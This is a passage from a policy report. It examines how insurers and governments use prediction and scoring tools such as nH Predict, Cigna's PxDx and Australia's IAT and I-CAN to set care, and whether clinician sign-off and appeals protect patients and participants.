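A rule-making challenge is the quickest to win, because the plaintiffs don't need to prove that the formula is inaccurate, but it is also the easiest for a state to get around. Arkansas brought in an emergency rule in less than a week, and a legislature that supports a formula can vote it into law. A notice claim gets people the reasons for a cut but leaves the cut in place if the reasons are good. Due process claims about accuracy achieve more, but they need expert evidence and years of work. By 2016 the Idaho plaintiffs' lawyers had earned over $400,000 in fees, and the state had not yet started on a new tool.

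Idaho provides the best evidence against the idea that courts recognised a right to human judgement. The plaintiffs asked for budgets based on approved care plans, and the judge refused, even though he had already found the formula unconstitutional and the state in contempt. He objected to the old appeals partly because a manager decided case by case what "health and safety" meant. He thought this gave her too much discretion, and he ordered the state to give her written standards.

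A better argument for allowing overrides comes from Winmill's reasoning that, because the tool would inevitably get some budgets wrong, the state needed a strong appeal process to correct them. Rechecking the answers can't correct an error in the model, so someone must be able to change the budget it produces. On this reasoning, a state that knows its formula underfunds one person in ten would struggle to defend a system in which no one can raise a budget. But the person with that power could be a program manager or a hearing officer, and need not be a clinician or have met the applicant. The decision also doesn't support letting assessors change the result on the day of the visit.

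The rulings have limited authority as well. The Arkansas decisions interpret state law, West Virginia's was preliminary, and Idaho's findings about the formula come from a trial court in a case that later settled. The appeals court in that case ruled on notices and on keeping budgets in place, not on how accurate a formula must be. Another judge could accept a tool with a similar error rate if the state tested it regularly and had a working appeals process.

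These cases would therefore help Joan's nurse only to a limited extent, even if Joan lived in Idaho. Joan could demand the reasons for level 5, the equations behind her compounding factors and a hearing before someone able to correct a mistake. The nurse's opinion that Joan needed level 6 would be evidence at that hearing, but the nurse would have no right to choose the level herself.

The most useful protection for people already in Idaho's programme has probably been the option of returning to an older, higher budget. They can do this without proving that the formula is wrong, but people who joined after the formula changed have no earlier budget to return to.

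## Does a clinician's signature protect patients when an insurer's tool predicts their care?

Arkansas and Idaho used formulas that set people's hours or budgets directly. Large US health insurers say their tools cannot do this, because only a clinician can refuse care on medical grounds. This rule applies only to refusals, and it should protect patients if the clinician reads the record and decides independently. The best evidence on whether clinicians do this comes from Medicare Advantage, where insurers use predictions to plan care after a hospital stay.

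### How nH Predict works

Older patients often go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, where nurses and therapists help them recover. A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed payment for each member, so it keeps more money if the member goes home sooner. In 2022, an average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650 and 30 days of home visits cost about $1,907, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Shorter stays aren't necessarily worse for patients. Some studies, including one of people with hip fractures, found that Medicare Advantage patients used less of this care and did as well or better, though most of the data are from 2018 or earlier.

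naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages this care for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. Its prediction tool is called nH Predict. The journalists Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT's *Denied by AI* (2023) that the tool takes in a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, then looks for similar people in a database of about six million patients. It estimates how much the patient will improve, how much help they will need at home and how long they will stay, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). nH Predict is therefore a predictive model based on past cases, unlike the fixed scoring rule in Australia's IAT.

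Medicare covers a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only in such a facility. A predicted length of stay does not show whether a patient meets those conditions. A prediction of 17 days is an estimate of how long similar people stayed. Some people with the same diagnosis, age and living situation will be ready to leave after 10 days and others after 25. If some of the earlier stays ended because an insurer stopped paying, the prediction will also reflect those decisions.

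About 2,000 care coordinators work for naviHealth, most of them on stays already under way. They are licensed professionals, such as nurses and physical therapists, who deal directly with the patient and the facility. On a review date, the coordinator collects the patient's records and either approves more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors. These doctors are the clinical reviewers, and only they can refuse more days.

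UnitedHealth says coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates and to prepare for discharge, for instance by ordering safety equipment. It says that coordinators remain responsible for the dates and that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

An insurer's prediction can affect when coverage ends even if the doctor reviewing the case never sees it, because the prediction can determine when reviews happen. An insurer can stop paying only after it has reviewed the case, so a patient reviewed on day 14 could lose coverage sooner than an identical patient reviewed on day 20. Extra reviews also create more chances for a wrong refusal. If each review had a 5% chance of one, a patient with three reviews would have about a 14% chance of at least one. Periodic reviews are still reasonable, since some patients recover early.

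### Were staff held to the prediction?

In November 2023, Ross and Herman reported in STAT that naviHealth had told its staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, after an earlier target of 3%. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. The target would be slightly looser if it applied to the average across patients. A coordinator with 20 such patients would then have just over three days to spare in total, and one patient who needed an extra week would use more than twice that.

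A target like this could lead to refusals even if every doctor decided honestly. Coordinators can approve more days themselves, but each approval beyond the prediction would count against them. It would be safer for them to refer the case to a medical director, who could then refuse it. The one-way rule requires a doctor's signature on refusals, but it doesn't protect a coordinator who is afraid to approve more days.

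The Senate staff cited STAT's reporting on targets but did not confirm it from the companies' own documents. They also described one patient's nH Predict report, from before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. It projected that the patient, who entered a facility on 3 June 2019, would need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth issued a refusal on day 17.

The match is suspicious, but one case can't establish a pattern, and even thousands of refusals close to the predicted day would be hard to interpret. Doctors may have followed the tool, the predictions may have been accurate, or coordinators may have scheduled reviews for those days. Researchers could get better evidence by hiding the prediction from a random half of coordinators and seeing whether their patients' coverage lasted longer. If it did, they could check whether those patients had met Medicare's criteria on the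 extra days.

UnitedHealth's own documents also seem inconsistent about how coordinators used nH Predict. Notes in a January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. UnitedHealth told the Senate staff that if this meant the tool decided on admissions, the presentation was wrong. Its 2026 court filing said coordinators had not used the tool for any part of these advance reviews since May 2023. The date suggests they used it for some part before then, which is compatible with the company's claim that doctors never relied on it to refuse anyone.

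### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023, alleging that the companies used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care. Payerchin's *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, published that month, reports that the case could involve thousands of people in 21 states.

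The best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, wrote that social media posts were still presenting this as breaking news nearly three years later. The figure comes from the plaintiffs' claim that more than 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but they also claim that only about 0.2% of members appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which is little basis for judging whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct.

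The two sides agree on only some of the facts. In UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), the company admits that Gene Lokken went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show a fractured leg and ankle, and that he had physical therapy in early July. It also admits that it received appeals on his behalf and that the care he had after the refusal was not covered. It denies using nH Predict as the plaintiffs describe or owing them anything.

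In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

This makes the doctor's signature central to the case. Under that promise, a patient might have a claim if software refused their care, even rightly, but not if a doctor wrongly refused it after a careful reading. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) applies the same logic to damages. One measure it proposes is the extra premium that members paid for a clinical review they did not get. UnitedHealth has since obtained permission to argue that the courts can't reopen prices filed with a regulator.

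The company wanted the court to deal first with whether doctors or nH Predict had refused the named plaintiffs, before the plaintiffs could gather evidence about everyone else. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025). She then decided what the company must hand over in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). The list includes documents on:

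- what nH Predict was meant to achieve, and whether its designers intended it to replace doctors' decisions
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care
- what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool
- how much it expected to save on post-acute care by buying naviHealth.

The staff records are the most important evidence on whether a clinician's signature protects patients, because they could confirm or disprove the reported 1% target. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the tool's source code, data or rules, so the case may show how staff used the predictions without showing how accurate they were. Elkins did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

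No court has yet decided whether the plaintiffs can represent other members. In the May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to ask to do so and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Some of these dates may have changed, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts an extra month and asked both sides to propose other extensions.

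### What the Senate found about refusals

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff obtained more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The staff's figures cover prior authorisation, in which an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. They show how often each company initially refused to pay for admission to three kinds of facility, but don't include stays that an insurer approved and later cut short.

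| Insurer and facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare: inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare: long-term acute care hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana: skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana: inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
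| Humana: long-term acute care hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS: skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS: inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS: long-term acute care hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose fastest. Across all three kinds of facility, it went from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. The public figure was the rate for all care, which did not show the increase at these facilities.

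nH Predict doesn't explain the table's figures well, even though 2022 was naviHealth's first full year of managing these admissions for UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare refused roughly 52,000 more requests in 2022 than in 2019, and about 40% of the increase came from rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals. UnitedHealth says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either, and Elkins accepted this when she ruled on what the company had to produce. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017, yet it refused a smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019. CVS refused more of them than UnitedHealthcare in every year.

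Company policy, staff training and the pandemic could all have affected the rates. Humana's refusals for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions on the subject. But Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic, and refusals in 2022 were only about 7% higher than in 2019. The subcommittee's staff considered the figures troubling whether software or people were responsible. The figures are strong evidence that insurers refused this care more often, but only weak evidence of the effect of any one tool.

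Refusal rates have remained high. The federal health department's inspector general found that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals, 54% for inpatient rehabilitation and 12% for skilled nursing, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

### How a tool that only approves can increase refusals

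All three insurers told the Senate staff that their automation could only approve requests and that people decided the rest. UnitedHealthcare's internal papers make this less reassuring. In 2021 the company tested a model that approved some requests automatically and left the rest to staff. Its minutes record "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". The company attributed the extra refusals to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed.

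That explanation may be correct. A tool that helps reviewers find relevant evidence should change some decisions, and some of the earlier approvals may have been mistakes. But the committee would have needed to know whether the tool was equally good at finding evidence for approval. If it mainly highlighted reasons to refuse, a reviewer could check every highlighted passage carefully and still get a biased picture of the patient.

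An insurer may also limit automation to protect its savings. CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that the model approved too many requests that the company thought should be refused. CVS calculated that refusing requests for inpatient facilities, along with similar measures, had saved it more than $660 million in 2018. In 2022 it shelved a plan to require fewer prior authorisations because the lost savings were "too large to move forward". An insurer that automates only approvals can decide how many requests to approve automatically and how many to send to people who may refuse them.

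### Cigna's PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Cigna's PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler than nH Predict. It compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis and flags combinations that Cigna does not consider acceptable. The comparison follows a fixed rule and involves no prediction. A Cigna doctor then signs the refusals.

ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending three minutes on each claim would have taken 15,000 hours, the full-time work of about 47 doctors over the two months. A former Cigna doctor said he could sign 50 refusals in about 10 seconds without opening a patient's file.

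Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, which sped up payment for routine, low-cost services and could not deny anyone care because patients had already been treated. This is an important difference from nH Predict, since nobody had to leave a nursing facility because of PxDx, but patients could still be left with the bill. ProPublica described a man who was charged $350 for a vitamin D test and got Cigna to pay only after an outside reviewer sided with him.

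Cigna could also argue that a doctor has little to add when a rule plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis. That would be a reason to let the software refuse the claim openly, just as Australia's IAT openly decides funding levels. A doctor's name on the refusal implies that someone with medical training considered the patient, which no one could have done at 1.2 seconds per claim.

### Which laws require a clinician to decide?

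US rules on these tools have multiplied since 2023, with important differences in their wording. The table compares the federal rules with three state laws and WISeR, a federal pilot programme.

| Rule | Started | Who must decide on a refusal | Limit on the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules and guidance | 2024 | A doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise | May help predict a stay, but the decision must rest on the individual's circumstances |
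| California's SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed doctor or other competent licensed professional | May not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas's SB 815 | September 2025 | A human reviewer | May not make a refusal, wholly or partly |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | July 2026 | The insurer's medical director, case by case | The director may not rely solely on another source's recommendation |
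| WISeR | January 2026 | A licensed clinician | May support the review but not make the final refusal |

California's word "modify" also covers partial refusals, such as a tool approving fewer days than the doctor requested. The Texas wording limits a tool's influence most strictly, because a tool that recommends a refusal arguably makes part of that decision. Arizona's "solely" is easier to satisfy, because a medical director who follows the software after glancing at one page of the record could claim to have relied on both the software and the record.

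These state laws offer little help to Medicare Advantage patients like Lokken, because federal law largely prevents states from regulating how their insurers decide on coverage. Tunheim dismissed most of the Lokken claims for a related reason. The federal rules matter most for these patients. Since 2024, an insurer may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that setting. It can use its own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established.

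In a February 2024 memo, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said that insurers may use software to help predict a patient's length of stay. But they may not end care based on the prediction alone, and must first assess the patient's condition. The Senate staff objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing that assessment. They recommended that insurers disclose how they use predictive tools and that the committees overseeing insurers' reviews write rules to limit the tools' influence.

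Enforcement is harder still. CMS announced routine and targeted audits for 2024, in which doctors would re-examine refused requests. Such an audit can find a refusal that breaks Medicare's coverage criteria, but it cannot show whether the reviewer spent 20 minutes on a correct refusal or signed it unread. CMS declined to require insurers to report which software they used and who took part in each decision, saying that the benefit did not justify the work for insurers.

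CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect data on refusals for each type of service and expects to require the data from 2027, though KFF warns that it will not be available for several years. Senators from both parties have demanded records from the same three insurers, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

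### WISeR brings the question to traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model introduces it for a short list of services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. CMS considers these services, such as skin substitutes for wounds and some knee operations, prone to overuse. Private companies use AI and other software to review requests, and CMS plans to run WISeR until the end of 2031.

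A licensed clinician must make the final decision to refuse a request. But CMS pays the companies a share of the money Medicare saves through their reviews, so the clinician works for a business that earns more when it refuses more. CMS says it will also adjust the companies' pay based on quality. Whether this deters wrong refusals depends on how much a company earns from each one, how much it loses when CMS finds one, and how often CMS finds them. For example, a company that earned $500 from each wrong refusal and lost $2,000 for each one CMS found would still profit if CMS found fewer than one in four.

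WISeR's refusal rate alone will be a poor measure of success, because a high rate could mean either that doctors were ordering many useless operations or that the companies were refusing useful ones. CMS could learn more by having independent doctors review a random sample of requests, including approved ones, without seeing the software's recommendations, and comparing their decisions with the original ones.

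### What would make a signature meaningful?

A reviewer needs enough time to reach a different conclusion from the tool's. The 122 doctors at naviHealth may have enough. If they had signed all of UnitedHealthcare's roughly 74,500 refusals in 2022, each would have signed about 610, or two or three per working day. Their actual workload is larger, because it includes approvals, ongoing stays and other insurers' patients. Insurers could settle whether reviewers have enough time by publishing how long they keep each record open, and a median of a few seconds would be hard to defend. Requiring a minimum time would be less useful, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

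Giving a reviewer more time helps little if the file is incomplete. UnitedHealthcare's system depends on what hospital staff enter online or say over the phone, and in 2022 naviHealth told its call handlers not to "guide providers" through the questions. This may have been meant to stop hospitals from learning which answers lead to approval, but it also meant that a nurse who misunderstood a question could leave out the most important fact. A reviewer who can phone the treating doctor might find the omission, but one who sees only the form may reasonably refuse coverage.

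The reviewer's file may also contain information that biases the decision. CVS's reviewers could see notes showing what its predictive tools had recommended, though the company said it did not direct them to read those notes. Asking reviewers to ignore a recommendation on their screen is a weak safeguard against automation bias. A simple alternative is to have them record their own decision before the software shows its recommendation. This would also let the insurer track how often the two disagree.

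Targets can undo all of this, even when they don't mention refusals. A goal for average length of stay or for cases closed per day can still push staff toward refusing care. Training can have the same effect. In 2021 Humana reminded its reviewers that long-term acute care hospitals were a "high-cost intervention". Insurers have to manage costs, but the price of a bed doesn't help a doctor apply Medicare's test for a nursing facility, which is whether the patient needs the care and can get it elsewhere.

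Reviewers may also focus on the wrong patients. In late 2022 UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to predict which refusals patients would appeal. They said the aim was to make the right decision earlier, which would be welcome if it applied to everyone. But if reviewers took more care only with the cases the model flagged, patients too ill or confused to appeal would get the least careful review.

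Staff objections can change an insurer's practice when managers listen. Some of Humana's reviewers objected to letters that suggested hospice as an alternative to a long-term acute care hospital. Medical directors removed the suggestion from the letters, although some training materials kept it. The reviewers were objecting to a template that affected many patients, and their objection cost the company little. But a coordinator who regularly approves more days than nH Predict estimates costs the insurer money each time. The personnel records in the Lokken case may show what happened to coordinators who did this.

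## Can an appeal correct a result that the assessor could not?

Whether an appeal can correct the result depends mainly on the legal test. A Medicare Advantage patient can win an appeal by showing that they meet the test of needing daily skilled care in a nursing facility. nH Predict's estimate is not part of that test, so whoever hears the appeal can ignore it. In Australian aged care, the score bands are the legal test, so a reviewer has to use the same bands as the assessor and will arrive at the same level if every answer in the questionnaire is right.

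Appeals under a law like this can correct input errors but not most model errors. Coding mistakes are an exception. If the software put people who score 24 in the wrong band, a reviewer could disregard it and follow the published rules, because those rules have legal force. But if the minister set the threshold in the wrong place, the reviewer would still have to apply it, because the threshold is part of the law.

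### Joan's options

Under section 557 of the Aged Care Act 2024, Joan can challenge her funding level and, separately, her priority category. The table lists the ways to change or question a result, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's assessment manual.

| Route | Who starts it | When | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return of the questionnaire | Delegate | Before the decision | A wrong answer |
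| Correction | Delegate | Within 42 days of the decision | A slip in recording the decision |
| Internal review | Joan | Within 28 days of the notice, unless the department allows longer | A wrong answer or a misapplied rule |
| Reassessment | Joan, or someone on her behalf | After a significant change | Answers that are out of date |
| Tribunal | Joan | After an internal review | A wrong answer or a misapplied rule |
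| Ombudsman complaint | Joan or a supporter | – | The department's conduct, through recommendations only |

The 42-day correction only covers slips, such as a wrong date or a service that the delegate meant to approve but left out. The delegate's original intention must be clear from the file. If new information changes the delegate's mind, the department will reject the correction request and expect a reassessment instead.

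Internal review is Joan's main option. A department official at the delegate's level or higher looks at the case afresh and can replace the decision. But the manual describes these reviewers as "subject to the same legislative limitations as the original decision maker", so when someone disputes a funding level, the reviewer checks whether any answer in the IAT was wrong.

The reviewer may ask Joan's nurse to explain the assessment. If the nurse replies that her answers were accurate and level 5 is still too low, she is making the best clinical case for Joan but also confirming that there is nothing to correct. Joan would do better with a physiotherapist's report showing that her functional score should have been 24, not 25. That would take her to level 8, though the review still couldn't give her level 6.

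A reviewer who suspects a mistake can ask for a second assessment on paper, usually by a different assessor. This is the closest Joan can get to a second opinion, though the department says it rarely asks for these assessments. The second assessor must not discuss the outcome with her, so she may first learn of it from the decision. According to the Aged Care Guide, reviewers had varied or set aside 132 decisions by about mid-2026.

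A reviewer's delay counts against the applicant. Under the Federal Register of Legislation's 2025 text of the rules, a delegate has 14 days to set a level, while a reviewer has 90 days to reconsider it. If Joan hears nothing in those 90 days, the law treats the original decision as confirmed. She would then have to go to the tribunal without knowing why the reviewer had not changed it.

Reassessment is for people whose circumstances have changed. The manual's examples include a carer who permanently stops helping, so Joan could ask for a reassessment when her daughter moves overseas. The reassessment wouldn't raise her level, because at her functional score every needs met score from 0 to 27 gives the same result. Even when a reassessment raises someone's level, the increase is not backdated to the first assessment. If the department decides she doesn't need a reassessment, she can ask for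 a review of that decision too.

### What the tribunal may substitute

Joan would have to pay to apply to the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), the independent body that reviews federal decisions on their merits. The tribunal could consider new evidence about her health and might require both the delegate and the internal reviewer to appear. It could then set aside the department's decision and make its own.

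A tribunal conducting a merits review generally has only the powers of the original decision-maker. It could find that Joan's functional score should be 24 and place her at level 8, but if it accepted a score of 25, it could not choose level 6, even if it found the nurse's reasoning persuasive.

An appeal may have more scope on compounding factors, because the September 2025 version of the rules doesn't define when they are significant. If the software found no significant factors for a man with memory loss and incontinence, he could argue that the tribunal should judge their significance itself instead of accepting the department's equations. The department would probably answer that this defeats the purpose of a consistent method, and later amendments may have ruled this argument out. It wouldn't help Joan, who already has the extra level.

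An Australian court could go further and strike down a rule, but generally only if the minister had no power to make it. The Idaho judge could reject a formula as unreliable because the US Constitution guarantees due process, but Australia's constitution has no equivalent guarantee.

Internal reviewers and the tribunal have the same powers as the delegate. If Parliament let delegates replace a clinically inappropriate result, as the Ombudsman recommended, reviewers would normally gain that power too. Giving an override only to assessors, or relying on the planned escalation pathway, might not extend the power to reviewers.

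### Disability budgets under the NDIS

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disability. Its existing plans depend much more on judgement than aged care levels do. By law, each support must be reasonable and necessary, and participants send in evidence from GPs and therapists. Planners can sometimes adjust a budget after hearing from the participant or reading a new report, according to *They calling it Robo Plan*, a page by MyCareSpace, a company that serves participants. The tribunal can weigh the same evidence. If an occupational therapist recommends 26 hours of help a week and the scheme funds 20, the tribunal can question the therapist and decide on 26.

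The government wants to replace this with "new framework planning". *What the new NDIS Needs Assessment Model means for participants in 2026*, by the provider NDSP, explains that trained assessors would use version 6 of the Instrument for Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN). I-CAN is a structured assessment of how much support a person needs. A delegate at the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the scheme, would then approve a total budget. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) says the total would come from the assessment and a budget method written into the scheme's rules.

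Participants would have some freedom in how they spend the money. The NDIA's *a new way of planning* distinguishes funding for "stated" supports, which people must use for a particular purpose, from a flexible budget that they can spend on any NDIS support. Plans would also last longer.

Staff would probably lose discretion over the total budget. Sylvanvale's *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to NDIS Planning*, a provider's summary, reassures participants that trained staff, not computers, will approve plans. MyCareSpace expected the system's figure to be essentially final. Both can be right, since the delegate in Joan's case also approves a level without having the power to change it. The assessor may not be a clinician. Camila's *NDIS Computer-Generated Plans*, a commercial guide, reports that an allied health background will be desirable but not mandatory. If so, letting assessors override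 the budget would not always replace the calculation with a clinical judgement.

Accounts of the tribunal's role also seem to conflict. In December 2025 MyCareSpace relayed a Guardian report that the tribunal would be unable to change a plan's total funding. A month later the department said that the review pathway would stay the same, with an internal review followed by the ART. The department was promising that participants could still reach the tribunal, but not that the tribunal could choose another amount. If the rules fix the method and give delegates no discretion, the tribunal will have none either. It could not simply add the six hours that the occupational therapist recommended. Someone would have to find and correct a mistake in the assessment, then run the calculation again.

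### Where the NDIS changes stood in late 2026

The government had planned to move the first participants in mid-2026, but in September the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) still listed updated planning rules among the subjects for consultation that year. The original start date had passed without settled rules, so it was not yet clear exactly how much discretion delegates or the tribunal would have. The tribunal's wider role appears to continue for people still on plans made under the old test.

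Parliament tightened another route, the early reassessment of a plan, in a law passed on 19 August 2026, according to NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026). Only participants, their nominees and children's representatives can now ask for one. They have to show a significant and ongoing change in the participant's function and support needs, or in the participant's living, education, work or informal support arrangements. The agency then has 90 days to decide whether to reassess. A participant whose budget was too low from the beginning, and whose life has not changed, has to appeal instead. People can still request short-term or urgent changes as plan variations.

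NDIA's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announced reductions to some support budgets over the following 12 months. If the new law requires a reduction, the tribunal can't waive it, however strong the participant's evidence.

### The reasons and the objections

The government bases its case for the new plans partly on the NDIS Review, which reported in 2023 and called for clearer assessments, more transparent funding decisions and more flexible plans, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* page. The other reason is cost, as the department says the scheme is growing far faster than any comparable programme, partly because individual budgets keep rising. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported that the May 2026 budget forecast A$37.8 billion in savings over four years from the wider reforms.

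A tribunal that can raise budgets case by case makes those savings harder to achieve. It also mainly helps people who appeal, many of whom have a lawyer or a determined relative. The government could fairly say that a binding method treats everyone else more equally. That supports applying one method to everyone, but it doesn't justify leaving the method's mistakes uncorrected.

People with Disability Australia (PWDA), an advocacy organisation, objected to being consulted without details of possible changes to the budget method, the most important part of the system. According to PWDA's *Submission on the NDIS Rules New Framework Planning* (2026), the government released a large volume of material on 23 January 2026, less than five months before the first participants were due to move. The material also left unclear how the I-CAN tools, replacement assessments and plan variations would work.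 The gap on replacement assessments is especially serious because, under a fixed method, a new assessment may be the only way to get a different budget.

Others made similar complaints. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing had received responses from 1,518 people and organisations by early March. Its report, *NDIS Rules Public consultation on new framework planning*, acknowledged that parts of the process had not met expectations. Respondents strongly wanted more information about the assessment and the budget method.

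### What makes an appeal usable

Joan has 28 days to explain in writing why her level is wrong. If she doesn't know her scores, she can say little more than that level 5 seems too low. With the scores and the table of bands, she would know that she needs evidence about one point of function, not proof that her daughter is leaving. NDIS participants will need the same information. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS new framework planning what we heard summary report* (2026), people said they did not understand how I-CAN scores would be used to set budgets, and they asked who would check any AI or computer system involved.

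They also worried that I-CAN might replace allied health reports or reduce the funding for them. This would hurt people most on appeal, because when a reviewer can correct only the answers, a therapist's independent report is the best evidence that an answer was wrong. Many participants could not afford one themselves.

An appeal is also hard to pursue on a reduced budget. Someone who should be at level 8 but is at level 5 misses about A$9,500 of care during a 90-day review. This matters less for new aged care applicants, because a level takes effect only when the government allocates a place, and many wait longer than 90 days for one. For people who already receive care, the simplest protection is to keep the old budget until the appeal ends, similar to how Idaho participants could return to an earlier budget without first winning their case. The agency would then pay for some care that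 the appeal finds was rightly cut. It could recover some of that money from people who lose, but this would also deter people with good cases from appealing.

The risk of a lower result is another deterrent. The aged care manual refers to a review producing a "different" level, which could be a lower one. For example, a man with significant compounding factors who scores 24 for function and 23 for needs met is at level 7. If the reviewer lowers his needs met score by one point, he moves to level 8 and gains A$20,000 a year. If the reviewer raises his functional score by one point, he falls to level 5 and loses about A$18,500 a year. A cautious adviser might tell him not to seek a review even if he has good evidence. A rule that a review can't reduce someone's funding would solve this, although the department would have to leave some overpayments in place until the next assessment.

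Many applicants also need help. A registered supporter, someone the older person has formally chosen to assist them, can pass on the person's request for a review but can't decide to make one. A representative can make that decision only with legal authority that covers it. These rules protect older people from relatives who act without permission, but they are easy to get wrong. The Aged Care Guide reported that reviewers found 102 requests had no legal standing. When a daughter requests a review in her own name, the department could phone her mother and ask whether she wants one.

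### Who doesn't appeal

Few aged care applicants challenge their results. The department received 989 review requests in the first five months of the new system. At the 2024–25 rate, assessors would have completed about 218,000 assessments in that time, which is fewer than one request for every 200 assessments. Many of the other applicants were presumably satisfied or had no reason to think an answer was wrong, but the figures don't show how many were too ill, confused or isolated to object. Idaho counted 859 participants with no guardian or close relative at home, which suggests that this group can be large. People with memory problems who live alone are likely to need more care, but they are unlikely to write a letter with reasons within 28 days.

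NDIS participants have been more willing to appeal. The Justice and Equity Centre's *NDIS Insights 2025 2026* describes a surge in cases at the tribunal. One likely reason is that the tribunal can still decide what support a person should get. If new rules take that power away, appeals may fall because they have become less useful. Officials could easily mistake that drop for evidence that the budgets are right.

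## How often are funding cuts wrong, and how can an auditor tell?

Nobody knows how often the IAT gives people too little. The nearest thing to evidence is the record of internal reviews. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests it had received under the new system, Liao reported. Reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 came from people with no legal standing to make them. The share of decisions that reviewers changed depends on which requests go into the denominator:

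| Requests counted | Number | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided on the merits (affirmed or changed) | 224 | 59% |
| All four reported outcomes | 541 | 24% |
| All finalised requests | 606 | 22% |
| All requests received | 989 | 13% so far |

Reviewers changed most of the decisions they examined, but about three in four requests led to no change. A critic could accurately cite the first finding and the department the second. The four outcomes do not account for 65 finalised requests. If reviewers affirmed all 65, the share of examined decisions that they changed falls to 46%, and if they changed all 65, it rises to 68%.

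At an earlier Senate hearing, officials said that reviewers had finalised 181 requests and reached a different decision in 24, or 13%, according to The Medical Republic. The later increase to 22% doesn't necessarily mean that assessments got worse. Officials can close an invalid request in days, while a disputed one may take months, so early figures will contain a smaller share of changed decisions.

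### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

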